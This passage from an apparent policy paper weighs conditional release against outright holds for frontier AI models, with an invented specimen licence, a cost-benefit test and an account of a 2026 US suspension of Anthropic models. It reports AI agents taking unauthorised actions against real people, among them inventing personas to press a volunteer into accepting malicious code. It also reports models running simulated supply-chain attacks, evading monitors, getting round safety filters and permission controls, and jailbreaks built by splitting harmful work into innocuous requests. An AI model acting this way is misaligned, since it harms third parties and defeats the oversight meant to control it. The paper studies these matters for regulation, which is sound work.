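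Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5.1 by country, limiting it at launch to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had developed its verification programme for life scientists in coordination with the US government. The two had also worked together in June, when Anthropic offered the previous version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. So Anthropic decided who could use the model, with some involvement from US officials, and a British hospital's security team presumably had to wait.

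Google also restricted initial access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

These releases suggest that developers can apply several of the terms in the table and still sell their models. Many developers also have some written policy to build on. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But developers can relax these terms whenever they like. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws at every level of access, although it had been stricter with Fable 5 less than three months earlier. This may well have been good for defenders, but no UK body had to approve it.

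A regulator would also have to watch for new ways to reach a restricted model. Anthropic vets people who want to use Mythos 5.1 directly, but the model also powers Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers. On 29 September OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A permission granted on 3 September for a chatbot and a programming interface might not have been meant to cover such agents. The regulator could avoid such disputes by listing the permitted products in the permission.

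### How well safeguards hold

A condition that requires a safeguard to stay on is only as effective as the safeguard itself. AISI tests models with their safeguards on to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and with some of them off to see what the models could do for someone who had defeated those safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Agents based on Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence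 of real harm.

AISI ran the whole test with the classifiers off, so nobody can tell how many of these actions they would have stopped. It also set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other ways to complete them. The test is better evidence of what these models can do than of how often they would do it in normal use.

Testers usually measure a model's safeguards by how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round the model's safety rules. When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the UK government announced that the time its testers needed had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tested. In May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking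 in AI* reported that AISI's team had got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours.

A jailbreak that takes a government team six hours to find could take an ordinary criminal weeks. But once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, other people can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it, so how quickly the developer responds matters about as much as how long the safeguard lasted. In February, AISI announced on its blog that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time experts need to find one may become a less useful measure of a safeguard.

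Safeguards also vary a great deal between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The estimate for the most expensive model was over a hundred times that for the cheapest. An order to "keep safeguards on" would therefore require very little of some developers, so a regulator would have to specify how strong the safeguards must be.

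Outside testers Anthropic hired had less success against Fable 5.1. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on it and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did get one by dividing the work into requests that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. Even so, a regulator should let its testers use other models, since real attackers would.

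OpenAI and AISI got different results when they tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI set traps in a simulated hacking exercise and found that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell for them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. AISI ran simulations that tested for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. It reported on 28 September that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

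Both results can be right, because the tests created different incentives and opportunities for unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already warned, in a 9 September addition to the system card, that a lack of observed failures does not make a model reliable in every setting. A regulator that had seen only OpenAI's result might have seen no need for a condition on unauthorised actions. This is a good reason for a regulator to run its own tests, or at least to choose who runs them.

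### A specimen decision

Suppose the regulator has examined Fir 3, which Fir Labs will offer only from its own servers. The decision below and all its facts and figures are invented.

The regulator's testers ran Fir 3 against 20 simulated company networks. It took control of 11 without help when its safeguards were off, compared with 2 for Fir 2, and none when they were on. After 30 hours, however, the testers found a general way round the filters, and Fir Labs needed four days to block it. They found nothing else that worried them.

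The regulator decides that the public may use Fir 3 with filters, and that a limited number of defenders may use the full version, which has no filters on hacking. It gives permission from 1 June to 30 November 2027 on these terms:

| Term | What Fir Labs must do | Evidence that would loosen or lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Users and cap | Offer the full version to no more than 200 UK security teams | Spot checks on 100 accounts find none that Fir Labs should have refused. The cap then rises to 1,000 |
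| Functions | Stop the public version from writing exploits | Open-weight models that anyone can download already write exploits as well as Fir 3 does |
| Safeguards | Keep the filters on for all public use, and ask before loosening them | New testers find no general way round in 200 hours, and Fir Labs blocks any smaller gap within a day |
| Identity | Let a checker chosen by the regulator verify each team and its users | Fir Labs' own checks agree with the checker's in at least 195 of 200 cases |
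| Monitoring | Keep logs for 12 months and report serious misuse within 24 hours of finding it | Nothing lifts this during the permission |
| Weights | Keep them on named servers | A new application, with tests of the model after somebody has removed its safeguards |
| Expiry | Stop UK service after 30 November unless the regulator renews the permission | The tests of safeguards and monitoring go well enough to justify permission without an end date |

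Fir Labs must send its evidence by 1 October, and the regulator will review the terms by 29 October. If the regulator is late, the permission continues on the same terms until the regulator decides, much as the Treasury proposes for provisional licences. If Fir Labs sends nothing, it must stop taking new customers on 1 October and tell existing ones that the service will end. Existing customers would then have two months to find another model.

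Fir Labs knows from the first day what it has to show. If the new testers break the filters after 40 hours but the spot checks go well, the regulator can raise the cap on security teams and leave the public version as it is, without having to decide whether Fir 3 as a whole is safe.

Each threshold would be hard to defend, because nobody can prove, for example, that 200 hours is right and 150 is too few. Fir Labs might also tune its filters to pass the tests it expects. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem in some of its tests of Astra by taking half the hostile prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training. A regulator could likewise keep some of its tests secret.

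Lifting the limit on exploits makes sense once other models have caught up, because the limit would then inconvenience Fir Labs' customers without protecting anyone. AISI found in July that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The limit on Fir 3 might therefore offer a lot of protection in June and much less by the October review. Defenders would have to use those months to repair their systems.

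### The same terms for published weights and internal use

Gorse, another hypothetical developer, wants to publish the weights of Gorse 2, a model that gets exactly the same test results as Fir 3. Meanwhile Fir Labs is using the unreleased Fir 4 to write its own software. If the regulator copied the decision on Fir 3, it would get these results:

| Term | Gorse 2, with published weights | Fir 4, in use inside Fir Labs |
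|---|---|---|
| Users and cap | Fails, because anyone can pass on a copy | Limits staff, but one person can run a thousand agents |
| Functions | Fails, because users can retrain the model | Gets in the way of staff who have to test the blocked functions |
| Safeguards | Fails, because users need not run Gorse's filters | Works, with exceptions for testing |
| Identity | Fails after the first copy | Works |
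| Monitoring | Fails, because Gorse cannot see what users do | Works if the regulator can inspect the logs |
| Weights | Forbids the release that Gorse asked for | Works |
| Expiry | Fails, because the copies keep running | Works if the law covers use before launch |

Nearly every term fails for Gorse 2 because it depends on something Gorse does after release. A filter on a hosted model sits between the user and the weights, but a user who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filter out. Gorse can train the model itself to refuse, but users can retrain it to comply.

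Gorse could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike a separate filter, this affects the weights themselves. AISI tested the method on open-weight protein models and reported on its *Blog* in October that it was effective and selective but might not survive further training. The result is encouraging, but it concerns specialised biological models. It may be harder to remove the knowledge needed for hacking from a general model that has to write good software.

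The regulator could still set terms that Gorse must meet before publication. It could require tests of Gorse 2 with the safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. It could also let Gorse offer a hosted version while defenders prepare. On the evidence in the specimen, though, it would have to refuse permission to publish the weights, because a model that takes over 11 of 20 networks without its safeguards would do so for anyone who downloaded it and removed them.

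For Fir 4, the regulator would need to put the terms in a developer licence so that they applied before launch. A model used internally can do harm through misuse by staff, theft of its weights or its own actions, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out.

Most of the terms would then work, and OpenAI already has similar rules. The system card for Astra describes encrypted copies of the model, tests it had to pass before staff could use it widely, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop its work. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply with these rules.

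The cap of 200 human users would need rewriting because it doesn't limit the number of agents. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's August investigation, and the cap would not have prevented that. A limit on how many agents can run at once, or on how much computing power they can use, would address the risk more directly.

Limits on functions are awkward too, because Fir Labs cannot find out whether Fir 4 writes dangerous exploits if its researchers may never ask it for one. The regulator could allow such requests on a closed network without internet access and forbid them elsewhere.

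Conditions on a model's release would have to rely mostly on monitoring, which isn't fully reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission controls, apparently to finish tasks users had set. Anthropic says this and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That rate is reassuringly low, but it could still mean almost 100 cases in a million responses, and it excludes any that the monitoring missed.

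The regulator also could not test Fir 4 from an ordinary account, because none exist. It would depend on inspections, on employees who report problems, or on evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes. A duty to report within 24 hours helps only once somebody has noticed the problem. In AISI's July incident, the agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's staff did not discover it until 28 July. They then contained it within about an hour.

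## Whether conditions are better than a hold

Conditions take work to write and check, and some will fail. A regulator that could only allow or block a launch would avoid most of that work, so conditional release is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. The closest thing to a test of an all-or-nothing order came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline.

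### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like their successors, they shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported the company's claim that the government explicitly approved the launch.

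On the Thursday, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, told the US Treasury Secretary that people could jailbreak the models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The two sides dispute what happened next. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says Anthropic refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

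Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. He required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, with no exception for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

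Lutnick's order formally restricted only who could use the models. Because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

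The order therefore worked as a worldwide hold, imposed three days after launch. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). The European Union had been offered Mythos 5 after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, because the restrictions had taken the best models away from defenders over flaws that other models could also find.

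### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, and the National Security Agency judged the company's first fixes inadequate, a US official told Axios. Access then returned in steps:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | A small group of trusted partners |
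| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | Open to the public, with an extra filter | US organisations approved in June, with wider access under discussion |

Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments.

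Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Within two weeks of imposing a hold, the government had devised its own conditional release. This suggests that officials who can only hold or release a model may soon want a third option. But the terms were loose, because Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols has no deadline and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the company had broken it.

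### Criticism and defence of the order

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the think tank Third Way, is one of the fuller criticisms of the order. It argues that the order did not follow any systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. Officials who had not taken part in the earlier tests acted on a phone call from a company reporting a jailbreak. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, and he doubts that a similar call about that model would have led to a similar order. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not explain its decision or say what had made the model safe. Sexton worries that customers cannot trust a clearance that may depend on how well a developer gets on with the White House.

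He wants mandatory vetting of frontier models before release, and a developer could not release a model that failed. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and decisions would be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that this kind of letter did not require their review. Other officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

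Kessler and Sexton could both be partly right, since a phone call may have prompted tests that then justified the order. Outsiders can't tell, because the government published neither the letter nor an evaluation. Anthropic says it found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the security experts made much the same point. But Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions, since OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners that month at the government's request.

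The episode is weaker evidence against holds in general. Lutnick acted after the launch, without a published standard, and under export law that has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. Parliament could write a better law on all three points. It would have a harder time fixing the mismatch between the finding and the order. Amazon had found a problem with hacking, but the order also took Fable 5 away from people who used it to translate letters.

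### Four premises

The argument for conditional release can be put as four premises, which are inferences from the FCA's gateways and the evidence on AI models:

1. A regulator can separate a model's danger from its benefit.
2. It can enforce the conditions it sets.
3. It knows enough to choose the right ones.
4. It makes better decisions when it has an option between yes and no.

#### Separating the danger from the benefit

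Finding a flaw in a program is the same work whether someone means to repair it or exploit it. A filter that stops attackers will therefore stop some defenders. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and after the suspension it blocked even more. If conditions reduce the benefit by the same proportion as the danger, a regulator could achieve as much by letting fewer people use the model.

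But a regulator can also give different users different access, as Anthropic did. The defenders with access to Mythos 5 kept the hacking abilities, which most of the public had never wanted. This works less well when dangerous users look like legitimate ones. A student who wants to learn about security has no employer to vouch for her and would probably have to do without those abilities.

#### Enforcing the terms

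Three financial companies let in tens of thousands of customers they had agreed to keep out, and testers keep finding ways round AI safeguards. A simple condition can also fail if the company has no way to apply it selectively. Lutnick's order banned foreign users, but Anthropic could enforce the ban only by shutting out all users.

His list of 26 June was much easier to apply, because Anthropic could match its accounts against named organisations. A regulator that asks how a developer will carry out a term before imposing it can avoid the worst of these failures, but it will still find some terms broken. Whether conditions are better than a hold then depends on how much harm the broken terms still prevent, since a restriction that is sometimes broken may be much better than none but much worse than keeping the model off the market. Nearly all the terms fail once a developer publishes a model's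 weights, so the premise is false for open-weight models.

#### Knowing which terms to choose

A British regulator might not see the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported on a letter, published in September, in which AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. People who do see the evidence may still disagree about what it shows. Sacks thought Amazon's jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic thought the jailbreak had produced routine defensive work.

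Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a common scale to deal with this kind of dispute. They propose to score a jailbreak on:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it.

A regulator could use a scale like this to decide when to tighten a condition. It would want its own testers to do the scoring, because a developer gains from a low score.

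A regulator that can only say yes or no to a release also has to decide in ignorance, and it may be wrong by much more. If testers worry about hacking but cannot say how likely an attack is, a regulator that can set conditions can restrict the model's use for hacking and allow its other uses. But if a model behaves strangely in ways nobody understands, no particular condition addresses the problem, and the regulator would do better to hold the model until somebody understands why.

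#### Having a middle option

An official who refuses a popular model will face complaints from its developer and customers, while one who approves a model that then causes a disaster will lose their job. Approval with conditions seems to avoid both outcomes, so officials may choose it when they should have refused. They may also attach conditions to harmless models to protect themselves.

Conditions give the regulator bargaining power too. One of Anthropic's three commitments covered future models, although the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5. In October, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The institute, which favours limited government, fears that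 officials could use such powers against a model they consider too "woke".

A statute could reduce this danger by allowing only conditions that address a risk the regulator has found in the model. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and the developer could challenge them before a tribunal, as a firm can when the FCA restricts it. The current test for conditions on a change in control would be too loose, because the conditions only have to appear desirable.

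These safeguards would do more to prevent improper demands than to prevent weak ones. A developer has good reason to challenge terms that are too harsh, but it will not appeal if they are too mild, and the public may never learn that the terms were weak.

### A test for when conditions are better

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement more precise. The test that follows is original and does not come from any published proposal.

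Let B be the benefit of releasing a model in full. Let H be the harm if things go wrong and p the probability that they do, so that pH is the expected harm. Conditions keep a share k of the benefit and remove a share r of the expected harm. If everything is in the same units, the regulator's three options are worth:

| Decision | Value |
|---|---|
| Full release | B − pH |
| Conditional release | kB − (1 − r)pH |
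| Hold | 0 |

Conditional release beats full release if the harm it removes, r × pH, is greater than the benefit it gives up, (1 − k)B. Dividing by r gives:

pH > (1 − k)B / r

It beats a hold if the benefit that remains, kB, is greater than the harm that remains, (1 − r)pH, or:

pH < kB / (1 − r)

Conditions are the best choice only when both are true, so the expected harm has to fall between the two limits. There is a gap between them only if (1 − k)/r is less than k/(1 − r). Multiplying out gives 1 − k − r + kr < kr, which reduces to:

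k + r > 1

The first premise, in numerical form, is that the conditions have to remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If a regulator let in a random half of Fir 3's users, that might remove half the benefit and half the harm. Then k + r would equal 1, and conditions would never be better than both alternatives.

Suppose instead that the full release of Fir 3 would be worth 100, and that its conditions keep 70% of the benefit and remove 80% of the expected harm. The lower limit is 30/0.8, or 37.5, and the upper limit is 70/0.2, or 350. Three levels of expected harm give three different answers:

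| Expected harm | Full release | Conditional release | Hold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 66 | 0 | Full release |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | Conditional release |
| 400 | −300 | −10 | 0 | Hold |

If the conditions removed only 10% of the harm, they would be better than full release only above 300, and better than a hold only below about 78. No number meets both requirements, so the regulator should either release the model in full or hold it. This is probably the case for models with published weights, because few conditions still work after the weights are published.

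The range also shrinks quickly as safeguards weaken. If the conditions on Fir 3 removed half the harm, the range would be from 60 to 140. A regulator that expected harm of 200 without conditions, and wrongly believed the conditions removed 80% of it, would approve Fir 3 expecting to gain 30 and would instead lose 30. This is a good reason to spend money on testing the safeguards as well as the model.

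### What the test leaves out

The regulator will not know p, since nobody has data on how often models like Fir 3 cause disasters. With strong safeguards, the regulator may not need a precise figure, because the upper limit of 350 is more than nine times the lower limit of 37.5. If half the testers think the expected harm is 50 and the other half think it is 300, they can still agree on conditions, but the test can't resolve a disagreement that runs from 5 to 5,000.

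It also treats the decision as final, although a regulator can learn more and change its mind. Suppose the benefit and harm of Fir 3 are spread evenly over ten months, and its expected harm over that time is either 20 or 500, with equal odds. A month of further tests would reveal which. On average, the options are worth:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Conditional release for all ten months | 18 |
| Hold for a month, then choose | 36 |
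| Conditional release for a month, then choose | 37.8 |

After the month, the regulator would release the safer version in full and hold the more dangerous one. Most of the gain comes from being able to choose again at that point. Holding the model during the first month is nearly as good as releasing it under conditions, but conditions are slightly better because defenders get some use from the model.

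That result depends on harm occurring at a steady rate and stopping when the regulator acts. If someone could use Fir 3 to steal a hospital's records in the first week, a hold would lose a month's benefit and end after the tests, but an order issued after the theft could not get the records back. Irreversible harm therefore makes the case for a hold stronger than the table shows.

Averages also don't show how severe the worst loss could be. A 1% chance of losing 10,000 has the same average as a certain loss of 100, but a country may recover from a hundred small losses and not from one large one. Most people would give up some benefit to avoid the large loss, even if the averages favoured release. The test also doesn't account for who bears the harm. If Fir Labs and its customers get the benefits and strangers suffer the losses, the total doesn't show the unfairness.

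### Where approval in advance fits badly

The difficulty of estimating harm affects any system that requires approval before release, with or without conditions. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) considers whether frontier AI would suit "approval regulation", in which a product must go through at least a minimum of experiments and a government licence depends wholly or partly on the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States this way.

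The two authors concluded that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if a government applied it simplistically. They identified four areas where it fits poorly.

One difficulty is defining the product. A pill has the same ingredients in every packet, but a developer can alter a model such as Fir 3, and a regulator would have to decide when the altered version counted as a new model.

Another is uncertainty about harm so deep that people cannot even give the odds, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If 3 of 1,000 volunteers in a drug trial develop liver damage, the FDA has some idea what to expect among a million patients. Tests of Fir 3 might show that it can take over a company's network, but not how many people will try to use it that way. The probability of harm is therefore unknown, which makes both refusal and approval hard to justify.

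Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI risks may be transmissible. A bad pill mostly harms the person who swallows it, so a trial with 300 volunteers limits the harm to about 300 people. An attack that one user carries out with Fir 3 could spread through software that millions of others rely on. This suggests that a cap that cut the number of users by 99% would not cut the harm by 99% if a single careless user could cause most of it.

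The last difficulty is that many organisations are involved in an AI system over its life. Fir Labs might train the model, a cloud company might run it and a software firm might build it into a product for dentists. A condition on Fir Labs would not bind the software firm unless the law or a contract extended it to that firm. Parliament could make Fir Labs answer for its business customers, as an authorised firm does for its appointed representatives, but Fir Labs might have 50,000 customers and know hardly any of them.

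Carpenter and Ezell stress policy learning and experimentation, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of the difficulties with approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a longer report that cites their work, is more favourable to approval regulation, but it too lists steps governments should take before applying it to frontier models.

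All four difficulties also affect a hold, because somebody still has to decide which models to block and on what evidence. The spread of harm most clearly favours a hold, since it lowers r. The emphasis on learning favours conditions, at least those with an expiry date. If Fir 3 were released under conditions, the regulator would see how people used it and could write better terms for Fir 4, whereas it would learn much less about use if Fir 3 were held.

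### The case for a plain hold

A hold takes effect quickly. Jassy raised his concern on a Thursday, and by the end of Friday no customer could use either model. The government then took two weeks to agree on a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 again. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, it would have been reckless to leave Fable 5 open to everyone while officials worked out the conditions. In an emergency, a regulator would lose days if it first had to identify suitable conditions, check that the developer could apply them and hear the developer's objections.

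A hold is also easy to understand. An official can check whether Fir Labs is obeying one by trying to use the model, but checking whether it is obeying seven conditions requires inspectors, logs and planted tests. A small regulator might enforce one simple rule well but a complicated permission badly.

Conditions would be of little use against a system that could defeat the body enforcing them, so r in the test would be close to zero. Alex Sobel, an MP, introduced a private member's bill in September that would ban AI capable of neutralising or circumventing the UK authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

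Lutnick's order was quick but only partly clear, because Anthropic knew that it had to take its models down but not what it had to do to restore them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the Commerce Department publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would remove it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published its framework for frontier models by mid-October.

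A hold on launches also does not stop a developer from using a dangerous model itself. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related criticism that clamping down just before release does not control or slow the development of more capable models.

The best argument for a plain hold is that it removes the temptation to approve a dangerous model on weak terms. Suppose ten models each have a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 400. The regulator should hold all ten. If it can only say yes or no, it might give in to pressure once and release one in full, for a loss of 300. If it can attach conditions, it might approve all ten, because each approval feels like a compromise. The total loss then depends on how good the conditions are:

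| What the regulator does | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Holds all ten | 0 |
| Holds nine and releases one in full | 300 |
| Approves all ten on terms that remove 80% of the harm | 100 |
| Approves all ten on terms that remove 50% of the harm | 1,300 |

If the regulator wrongly gave in ten times but attached strong conditions each time, the public would still be better off than if it had given in completely once. With weak conditions, the public would be much worse off. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often an AI regulator would give in under either system. But they suggest that a power to attach conditions is dangerous without a minimum standard for those conditions.

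FCA authorisation has a minimum of this kind. The FCA can limit Alder to professional clients, so Alder has to meet the threshold conditions only for that smaller business, but the FCA cannot use a limitation to excuse Alder from meeting them. By inference, an AI statute could set a maximum level of risk for a model with its conditions in force. If the regulator's testers could get Fir 3 to take over company networks with every safeguard on, the regulator would have to refuse permission, however much Fir Labs offered to report.
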